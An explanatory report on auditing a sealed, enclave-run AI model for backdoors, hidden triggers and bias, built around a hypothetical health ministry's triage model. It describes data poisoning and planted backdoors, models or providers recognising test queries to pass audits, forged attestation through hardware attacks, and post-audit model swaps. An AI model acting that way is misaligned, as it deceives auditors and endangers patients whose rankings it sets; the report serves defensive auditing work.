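# Auditing a sealed AI model for backdoors and hidden behaviour without access to its weights

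## What a sealed model is and what its recipient can see

A sealed model is an AI model that runs on its recipient's own hardware while encryption keeps the recipient from reading its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Hospitals, banks and governments want to process their records on machines they control, while developers want to stop anyone from copying models that were expensive to train. A cloud service keeps the weights on the developer's servers but requires customers to send their data there, and a freely downloadable model keeps the data in-house but exposes the weights. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (2026), presents sealing as the one arrangement that protects both. NVIDIA sells the hardware, but its description is fair as far as secrecy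 goes, though keeping the weights and data secret has no bearing on how the model behaves.

Suppose a health ministry runs a sealed language model on its own servers. The model takes referral letters and nurses' notes and outputs a suggested order of urgency, which a clinician then confirms or changes. The ministry is invented, but such customers exist. When Google made its Gemini models available inside customers' own data centres, NVIDIA named the public sector and healthcare among the fields that stood to gain. Eventually a parliamentary committee, or the family of a patient who waited too long, will ask what the ministry knows about the model, and the ministry will have to decide what it can truthfully say.

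### How the weights arrive and run

The fullest plain account of sealed delivery is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which a security company and an AI developer wrote together. In outline, their reference design works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the description of the model's architecture. It puts the decryption key in a key service, a system that releases keys only under a fixed policy. The encrypted files can then sit on ordinary disks.
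2. The recipient starts a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on its server. This is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Even the operating system has no way in, and the hardware switches off the usual debugging tools.
3. The hardware computes digital fingerprints of the software in the enclave and signs a statement that reports them. This is attestation. The statement also carries a public key that the enclave has just generated.
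4. The key service compares the statement with the developer's policy. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can unlock it, and sends it over. If they do not match, the weights stay locked.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and loads the model.
6. The recipient's staff send queries and receive answers.

The weights have to be readable somewhere, because running a model requires arithmetic on the actual numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protected zone must cover both. Some graphics processors, including NVIDIA's H100, have the necessary encryption and attestation built in. Engineers can connect those without it to an enclave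 on the main processor, a workaround that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". Designs that shield only part of the computation to save time have proved less secure. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) recovered the protected weights from one such design in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

### Who sees what

The developer has seen the weights, the training data and its own test results, and it sets the policy for the keys. In NVIDIA's design, it does not see the inputs and outputs, which stay with the customer. The ministry chooses the inputs, receives the outputs and decides what logs to keep. It also owns the disk that holds the encrypted model file, but it can learn little from that file beyond its size.

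It is less clear whether the ministry can read the software that surrounds the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the enclave program's source code, because that program handles one party's weights and another party's data. They add that if the developer alone builds the program, nobody else can be sure it contains no extra function for leaking the data. But in the *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* part of NVIDIA's blueprint, the developer builds and signs the software image, and the customer's side launches it. A ministry that wants to audit the software therefore has to ask for the source code, and for a way to check that the build matches it, before signing the contract.

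The hardware vendor ordinarily sees neither the weights nor the patients' data, but both sides depend on it because its chips provide the isolation and the attestation relies on its signing keys. They also have to accept some of its work without verifying it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study that pieces together how NVIDIA's Hopper chips protect data, identifies the lack of public specifications as one of the main obstacles to analysing the chips.

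A regulator sees nothing by default, only what a law or a contract entitles it to demand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors hired by the audited organisation (external auditors) from those who are not, such as regulators and journalists (third-party auditors). An auditor's access to a sealed model depends heavily on who hires them. An auditor brought in by the ministry gets only the ministry's view of the model, because the ministry cannot grant access it does not have. Deeper access requires the developer's agreement or a legal power to compel it.

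### Levels of access

Auditors sort these differences into levels of access. The scheme here comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has it. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities (the likelihoods the model assigns to each possible next piece of text) or selected activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input). White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients (measures of how much the output would change if a number inside the model or in its input changed slightly). It includes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

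Casper and colleagues add two terms. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run white-box analyses indirectly, without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the model's history and surroundings: training data, code, documentation, and the developer's internal test results. An auditor can have it with or without any of the other levels.

The table condenses their summary of which techniques each level permits. An "attack" here is an input an auditor builds to provoke a failure.

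| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sets of test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks written by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks developed on another model and tried on this one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated search for attacks, using outputs alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
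| Search guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks that use gradients or alter activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability (tracing how the model computes an answer) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewing training data, source code and methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

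The grey-box column assumes that the auditor receives token probabilities, a common form of grey-box access. A deployment that exposed more would let the auditor do more. The two white-box columns differ only in the last row, so a developer can refuse to let anyone copy the weights and still allow every kind of internal analysis in the table.

The ministry is in the first column. It moves to the second if the enclave program returns token probabilities with its answers, which is a small request but easy to forget. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous one.

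### What a sealed copy offers that a cloud service does not

A customer with a sealed copy is in the table's black-box column, as is a customer with an ordinary cloud subscription. The sealed copy's advantage is that it lets the customer test under better conditions.

One of them is a model that does not change. The ministry has a particular set of files, and the weights stay the same as long as those files do. A cloud provider, by contrast, can change the model it serves under the same name. Sharif's draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, lists providers that silently substitute a weaker model among the threats to users.

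Privacy protects the audit as well as patient confidentiality. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows an auditor's test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A ministry that tests a sealed copy on its own servers can keep its questions private. A hosted service can also offer this privacy. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see enterprise customers' data*, describes one that uses the same enclave technology to hide customers' queries from the developer, Cohere, and from the cloud provider.

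The ministry can also run more tests on its own machines than in the cloud, where the provider limits queries. For Claude models on Amazon Web Services (AWS), either Anthropic or AWS sets the rate limits, depending on the service the customer picks, according to Anthropic's documentation. On its own machines, the ministry can run a million test cases over a weekend if it has enough processors.

The most prominent offer on the market shows how a ministry can lose all of these advantages through the way the deployment is set up. This offer, announced in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their use of AI* (2026), made Claude models available inside customers' own data centres for the first time in December 2026. The customer supplies space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, so the offer is close to a sealed model but not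 the strict case, in which the recipient runs the hardware itself. Queries and answers stay on the premises, but Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) notes that the installation remains linked to a regional AWS data centre for management. Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026) observes that AWS and Anthropic decide which models arrive and when. Cornelißen also found no independent check of AWS's promise that its own staff cannot reach the workloads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do cite an outside review of AWS's operator controls, but it dates from 2023, before the hardware generation on which the new offer relies.

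The model stays unchanged only if the ministry alone can install updates. To keep its tests private, the ministry must control the logs and the network connections, and the enclave program must not send copies elsewhere. The enclave can reach the outside only through programs on the host machine, so a ministry that runs its own host can close every connection the model does not need. The number of queries the ministry can run depends on the licence terms and on whether the enclave program meters them.

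The ministry may not be able to keep the version it tested. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a draft standard from OPAQUE under which a developer can withdraw access to the weights after delivery if the agreed conditions change. The ministry's ability to keep using the model depends largely on where the key service runs. NVIDIA's blueprint puts it on the customer's premises, which should let the model restart without contacting the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the developer controls the key service and only software rules protect it, the developer can no longer be assured that its weights are safe. Developers who take that warning seriously will run the key service themselves, and their customers will then need the developer's consent each time the enclave has to fetch the key again.

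Such settings do not affect whether the ministry can inspect or retrain the model. In the reference design, the enclave program loads and runs the model but has no function that lets the ministry read its weights, compute gradients or train it further.

### Three things that could be wrong with the model

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger could be a phrase in a referral letter, or a date. Hidden behaviour is a broader term for any tendency the model has but does not disclose when asked, with or without a trigger. The ministry has three worries, which differ in who, if anyone, knows about the problem.

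The developer, or someone on its staff, may have planted a backdoor. Whoever planted it would know the trigger and have reason to conceal it, so the developer's assurances, and any records it could have edited, would be very weak evidence.

A backdoor may also have entered through poisoned data, which is text that an outsider slipped into the developer's training data. Sharif cites research from 2025 in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models, regardless of model or dataset size. In this case the developer will sincerely deny that there is a backdoor. It is also best placed to help the ministry, because it holds the training data that would have to be searched for the poisoned text.

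The remaining worry is that the model has picked up a bias or tendency that nobody intended. It might, for example, rank patients lower when their notes are brief or have been translated from another language. A bias like that has no trigger and operates in everyday cases, so ordinary testing has a decent chance of finding it. But Casper and colleagues caution that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

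The ministry cannot tell a backdoor that the developer planted from one introduced by poisoned training data. Cen and Alur list the developer's intentions among the things black-box audits cannot establish. If the ministry's testers happened to find a trigger, they could report that the model has a backdoor, but they could not tell from the trigger alone who had put it there.

### What the ministry has to answer

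The committee's questions will probably be blunter than these, but they come down to the following:

- Is the model that the ministry's staff tested the same one that is ranking patients today?
- Does it rank equally urgent patients alike, whatever their age, language or district?
- Does it favour some company, group or government, and would it admit this if asked?
- Could an unknown phrase or date change its rankings, and has anyone searched for one?
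- If every test came back clean, what is the ministry still unable to rule out?
- Who could examine the inside of the model, and would the developer let them?
- What happens to that right if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the key?

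## Confirming that the model tested is the model in use

An audit result applies to the version of the model the auditor tested. If the ministry runs its tests in March and an update arrives in April, the committee can learn little from the March results about how the model ranked patients in May. The ministry therefore needs evidence that the model tested and the model in use are the same.

The ministry can compute a hash of the encrypted model file on the disk, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the hash is the same in May as in March, the file is the same. But the ministry cannot see which file the enclave program loads or what that program does with the model's answers, so it needs attestation to check those.

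### The attestation check

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the check in detail as part of their report on a pilot with a Google DeepMind model. For the ministry it would go like this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model.
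2. The ministry sends the enclave a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and requests a report.
3. The hardware adds the nonce to the hashes and the enclave's public key, and signs the report.
4. The ministry checks the signature against the chip vendor's certificates, which vouch that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. It checks that the report contains its nonce. A report saved from before an update would contain a different one.
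6. It compares every hash with the value it expects. A single mismatch means that something has changed.

The graphics processor needs its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the graphics processor and the main processor each produce a report, and the ministry has to check both.

The hashes from step 1 may not include the weights, which often load after the software has started. The enclave program can hash the encrypted model file as it loads and add the result to the signed record. The ministry then compares that hash with the one it computed from its own disk. If the developer encrypts the same weights again with a new key, this hash will change although the model has not. Hashing the weights after decryption avoids this false alarm, but Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in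 AI Governance*, warns that if a program hashes them too early in loading, two models that behave differently could share a hash.

### What a match proves

If every hash matches, the ministry knows that the software is the same as before and can apply its March results in May. It still cannot tell from the hashes what the software does.

Reproducible builds let the ministry check which source code a hash belongs to. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. An engineer at the ministry can read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result has the hash given in the report. The ministry can also leave this work to outsiders because, as Trask and colleagues point out, one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swapped program.

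Complex software often fails to meet this standard, as did parts of the Google pilot. According to Gloria Z, a common substitute is a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the code and signs a statement linking the program to its source, but the ministry then has to trust that service.

The weights have no source code for an engineer to read, so without a proof of how the developer trained the model, a matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed. If they contained a backdoor when they were first hashed, they still contain it, and the hash will still match. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications, and writes that "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." A badly trained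 or biased model passes attestation as easily as a good one.

### What the hashes have to cover

A patient's place in the queue depends on more than the model's weights. The enclave program puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every referral letter, and it may filter the answer before a nurse sees it. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each of these can change a ranking without any change to the weights, so each needs its own expected value.

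In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes for the model, scoring criteria, prompt template and software when it adopts the policy. Bicakci would rather have an independent body keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. The ministry would have the same conflict, since it could change the list to match whatever it was running.

It is easy to leave something out of the measurements used for attestation. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasised incomplete measurement. Start-up options and environment variables can switch parts of a program on or off without changing its code, so measuring the code alone would miss them. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker who finds one does not have to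 break any cryptography.

Other things change after the enclave has started and the hardware has recorded its hashes:

- **The clock.** Since a trigger can be a date, the ministry should find out where the enclave gets the time and, if the host supplies it, run some tests with the clock set forward.
- **Network access.** A program that consults an outside server can change its answers while its hash stays the same, which is one more reason to close unneeded connections.
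- **Updates.** A program that downloads a new filter list every night keeps its hash while its behaviour changes. Anything it downloads should go through the same approval as the program itself.
- **The running system.** Someone who breaks into the operating system could replace files after launch. A stripped-down system without remote login or software installers leaves an intruder less to work with.

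Even a complete set of hashes describes only one enclave. The same server could run a second enclave with a different model, and a patient's letter might go to that one instead. The public key in the report should prevent this by tying the connection to the enclave that produced the report, but recent research casts doubt on that. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to a connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server while diverting the data to a compromised one.

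Bicakci's enclave signs every answer together with a timestamp and hashes of the submitted document, the full input and the software. An answer from a different enclave would lack the right signature, unless someone had stolen the key. If a family asks about a ranking from May, the ministry could also use these records to show which model and prompt produced it.

### When there is no attestation

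If a deployment offers no attestation, or its attestation doesn't cover the weights, the ministry can compare the model's answers with a reference, meaning a copy or record of the model it believes it is using. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such comparisons work on commercial services, where a provider might save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. Their main substitute was a quantised copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision. They used open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, so they always had a true reference.

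Methods that relied only on the models' text output did badly. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version to tell originals from quantised copies, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about chance. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same approach when the models were entirely different. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family and developer but not its precision, and a line in the system prompt could often make it give a false name. Standard tests did little to distinguish copies from originals. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. On a harder science test, the copy scored higher. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

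A more careful test compares the whole spread of answers. It uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is an average over many such pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. The tester shuffles answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the result each time, to find out how large a value chance alone could produce.

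Cai and colleagues set the test's false alarm rate at 5%. On smaller models, the test detected a quantised copy in fewer than 20% of trials. It did better on larger models, but when one answer in five came from the substitute and the rest from the genuine model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

Token probabilities gave the strongest signal, because even a small change to the weights shifts them. But four of the eleven providers the researchers surveyed in March 2025 did not return them. They also vary with the type of graphics processor and the software version. With randomness turned off, none of 100 test answers from commercial services exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model.

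The ministry has no readable copy of its model to compare against, but it can record the answers and token probabilities during the audit, then replay the same questions later. Using the same machine and settings should remove most of the drift, which is a good reason to insist on token probabilities in the contract. If the program returns only text, a new version with a backdoor would probably pass unless one of the saved questions triggered the backdoor. A program designed to deceive the ministry could also recognise the saved questions and return the old answers.

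*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes spot checks for models too large to fit inside an enclave. The provider publishes a hash of the model and commits to hashes of intermediate values as it computes each answer. Afterwards, the client picks parts of the calculation at random, and an enclave recomputes only those. The provider cannot predict which parts the client will pick, so repeated cheating is hard to hide. A purely mathematical proof would need no trusted hardware, but the paper cites a system that takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

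Cai and colleagues conclude that enclaves are the most robust option. In their trial on a busy server, an enclave slowed the model's output by less than 3%. The drawback is having to trust the chipmaker.

### How far to trust the hardware

Anyone who obtained the secrets that the vendor builds into each chip, or could issue the certificates that authenticate them, could produce valid reports for software that never ran. The lowest layer of firmware is also closed-source. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because that firmware is identical for every customer, so it is poorly suited to targeting one of them. Large buyers sometimes inspect it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel. Even so, in August 2026 Intel issued updates for high-severity vulnerabilities in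 the same enclave technology (Intel, 2026).

Physical attacks are a more serious problem, because updates cannot fix them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand, and could then sign a report for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, needed $159 of parts and brief access to the server, and on Intel machines they made a rogue program pass attestation as a trusted one. In its response to the first attack, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such attacks are outside what its chips protect against, and AMD takes the same view.

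Locking the server room does not rule out every attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can forge valid reports on AMD machines, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another that extracts the root secret from AMD's older Milan chips.

As the recipient of the sealed model, the ministry is the party best placed to attack the hardware. It holds the servers and controls the software on them, which is all that DDRop requires. The developer therefore cannot rely on the chips alone to keep its weights from a determined customer. The committee should not treat an attestation report from the ministry as independent proof either, since a dishonest ministry could forge one. The ministry's own checks are less affected because it has no reason to deceive itself. Its main risks are a rogue technician or a server altered before delivery. If a supplier operates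 the machines, as AWS does in its on-premises offer, the ministry also depends on that supplier's staff.

Ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not who has custody of it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each chip it guards, so that a verifier can reject reports from any other chip. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The scheme works only if the organisation is trustworthy, so for the committee's purposes a regulator that has inspected and sealed the servers should sign the certificates.

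### Re-testing after an update

The ministry should turn off automatic updates and work through this list each time the developer or a hardware vendor releases one:

1. Get a written account of the changes and the new expected hashes, and lodge both with the independent body that keeps the approved list.
2. Keep the old version, and access to its key, until the new one passes. The licence has to allow this.
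3. Have an engineer rebuild the software from source and compare the hashes.
4. Check that the firmware meets the vendor's latest security minimum and that the vendor has not revoked the machine's certificates.
5. Run the attestation check with a fresh nonce on every server that ranks patients, for both the main and the graphics processors.
6. Compare the old and new hashes one by one. If the weights have changed, repeat the whole audit. If the enclave program, system prompt, filters or settings have changed, repeat every test of the model's answers. If only firmware or drivers have changed, replay the saved questions and investigate any shift in the token probabilities.
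7. Record the exact time of the switch, so that the ministry can match any patient's ranking to the version that produced it.

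## Measuring ordinary behaviour and bias from samples

Once the ministry knows which version it is running, it can measure how the model behaves by sending it referral letters and scoring the answers. It first has to define a failure, for example as a ranking that two clinicians who read the same letter both judge dangerously low. A stricter or looser rule would give a different failure rate from the same answers, so the ministry should write the rule down before it sees any answers.

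### What a clean run proves

Say the model fails on a fraction p of all letters. The chance that it passes on one letter drawn at random is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes on n independent letters is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same shortcut, called the rule of three, to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

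After 3,000 clean letters, the ministry can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method, in that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a run of 3,000 letters would come out clean at most one time in twenty. A faulty model is much more likely to pass a smaller test, as Kaur (2026) calculates for several test sizes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table lists such chances next to the bound.

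| Clean letters | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

If the ministry handles two million referrals a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 2,000 dangerous rankings. To lower the bound to one in a million, the ministry would need about 3 million clean answers. Its machines could produce those in a few weekends, but it would also need 3 million different letters and clinicians to score the results. Several ministries that run the same version could pool their letters, but they would have to trust one another's reports. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier work on shared audits did not consider dishonest participants.

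A single failure among the 3,000 letters would raise the bound to about 0.16% and prove that the model can fail in that way. No number of clean answers can rule out such a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each sampled query produces the unwanted behaviour. To forecast behaviour beyond the sample, they extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries. The ministry could use the method to estimate from a few thousand letters what might happen over a few million, but unlike the 3/n bound, the forecast depends on the trend continuing.

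### Which letters the bound covers

The formula assumes that the letters are independent. If the ministry writes 120 basic letters and makes 25 variants of each, the resulting 3,000 letters provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones, because a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of letters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per basic letter and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 letters then provide as much information as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

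The bound also holds only for the kind of letters the ministry sampled. A bound calculated from three thousand letters from city hospitals in June does not apply to rural clinics in January. Kaur describes an extreme case in which every failure falls among inputs that the test almost never samples but that make up almost all of real use. The model could then get a perfect test result and still fail nearly 100% of the time in use.

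Published test sets are a poor substitute for the ministry's own letters. Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of similarity, the requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The gap is expected, because the collections were designed to contain attacks rather than everyday questions, but it means a good score on such a set is weak evidence of how a model handles referral letters.

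The same limit applies to each group within the sample. If only 60 of the 3,000 letters concern patients who speak a minority language, the bound for those patients is about 5%. The ministry should therefore draw extra letters from small groups and report a separate bound for each. If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that never occurs in ordinary letters, random sampling will miss it, however large the sample.

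### Testing for bias with matched pairs

To test for bias, the ministry can send the model two versions of a letter that differ only in the patient's group. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that, because the clinical picture is identical, the changed detail must have caused any difference in the answers, although the test can't show why the model responded to it.

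That reasoning fails if the model's answers vary by chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, swapped the patient's gender in cases given to five language models. Its threshold, set in advance, allowed for random changes in up to 5% of pairs. All five models exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its ranking in 12.0% of pairs and Gemini-3-Flash in 11.7%. Both tended to underrate women's urgency. When the ranking changed, DeepSeek ranked the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often. The ministry can measure its own model's randomness by sending some letters twice, unchanged.

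A bias test should check whether a model recommends more care for some groups as well as less, because a test for neglect alone would miss the first kind of difference. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than they sent the reference group. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

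Changing a label may not be enough, because subtler cues in the patient's description can also shift a model's answer. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines such cues. For the ministry, they might include an address, a name, or stiff phrasing in a translated note. It could test them by having someone rewrite letters more briefly or awkwardly while keeping all the clinical facts. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses a language model to write the altered versions. This would save time, but clinicians should check that they still describe the same illness.

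### How many letters a bias test needs

Suppose the ministry wants to detect a gap in which the model marks 50% of one group as urgent and 47% of another. If it uses different letters for each group, the number it needs per group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many letters.

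Matched pairs remove most of that variation, because both versions describe the same illness. Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap, so the share of such pairs, D, replaces the second bracket:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / 0.03²

If D is 12%, about the rate *EQUITRIAGE* found for two models, the ministry needs roughly 1,050 pairs, or 2,100 queries instead of 8,700. It may need fewer, because the 12% includes every change of urgency level, and many of those changes would not move a patient between urgent and not urgent. If the two answers in a pair were as unrelated as answers about different patients, D would be about 50% and pairing would save no queries.

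Pairs isolate the effect of the detail that changed. Separate samples of real patients also capture the effects of everything that tends to go with group membership, such as shorter notes, but mix them with the effects of real differences in illness. A gap between real groups is a reason to investigate, and pairs can then help find the cause.

Neither design detects a fault that affects everyone equally, so a model that underestimates the urgency of every patient's stroke would pass a bias test. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash put 1.6% of cases in the most urgent category, compared with 16.8% in the human triage records. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* also found that the models it tested underused the most urgent category.

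The more groups the ministry compares, the more false alarms it will get. At 5% significance, twenty comparisons produce one false alarm on average if the model is entirely fair. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but each comparison then needs more letters.

Failing to find a gap is not evidence of equal treatment either. With only 200 pairs and D at 12%, the test would miss a real three-point gap about three times in four. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. If the ministry presumes the model is fair, a small test favours the developer. For a system that ranks patients, the ministry would do better to presume a gap of more than three points until it has enough data to rule one out.

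### When the provider recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model treats test letters like real ones. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case where that assumption failed. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. The company then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, without checking advertisements systematically.

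A provider can change the result of a fairness audit by altering very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues study audits that measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups' shares of favourable answers. To hide an excess gap g, a provider has to change at least g × n answers, where n is the number of test cases in the smaller group. In a test of 400 cases split equally between the groups, hiding one percentage point takes two altered answers.

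The developer of a sealed model cannot watch the ministry's queries if the ministry has closed the network connections, so it would have to build any ability to recognise tests into the weights or the enclave program before delivery. Matched pairs are especially easy to recognise when two almost identical letters arrive in quick succession, and a program could return the same ranking for both. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

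A provider could also switch models after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the provider may install any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They measure how far the parity gap could differ between two such models. For models flexible enough to fit any data, the largest possible difference is 2 − (a + b), where a and b are the fractions of each group's possible cases that the auditor has queried. The gap can run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 2 means the auditor has learned nothing about it. Querying a tenth of each group only reduces the difference to 1.8. This difference depends only on how many questions come from each group, not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing them beats random sampling.

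Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much bias a provider can always add after passing an audit. When a model marks half the patients urgent in each of two groups of 5,000, a provider that favours one group would want to change that group's 2,500 "not urgent" answers and the other group's 2,500 "urgent" ones. If the auditor checks 1,000 of these 5,000 answers, the provider can still change the other 4,000, which is enough to open a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups' rates of "urgent" answers. This calculation assumes the provider can shape its model without limit. In experiments with ordinary models, the added bias was smaller and shrank as the audit grew, but it did not disappear.

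Sampling can still work despite these results, which depend on the provider choosing the second model after it knows which cases the auditor checked. The ministry can prevent that, because unchanged hashes rule out a second model and the developer fixed the weights before the ministry drew its letters. As long as neither the weights nor the program can detect the test, the usual statistical guarantees of a random sample hold in full. An update removes this protection if the developer has seen the old letters, so the ministry should draw new ones for each version as well as replaying its saved questions.

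### What the auditor has to know

*Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* (2026), the doctoral thesis of Augustin Godinot, who co-authored both the 2024 and 2026 studies, examines the least an auditor must know beyond the model's answers. It considers three kinds of additional information: labelled data, knowledge of the type of model, and fingerprints that reveal a later change of model. For a sealed model, attestation already reveals such a change. Knowing the type of model helps when the model is simple. In the 2024 experiments, linear models trained on large datasets left a provider little room to manipulate, while some tree-based models left almost as much as possible. A large language model is more flexible than either, so the ministry has to rely mainly on labelled data.

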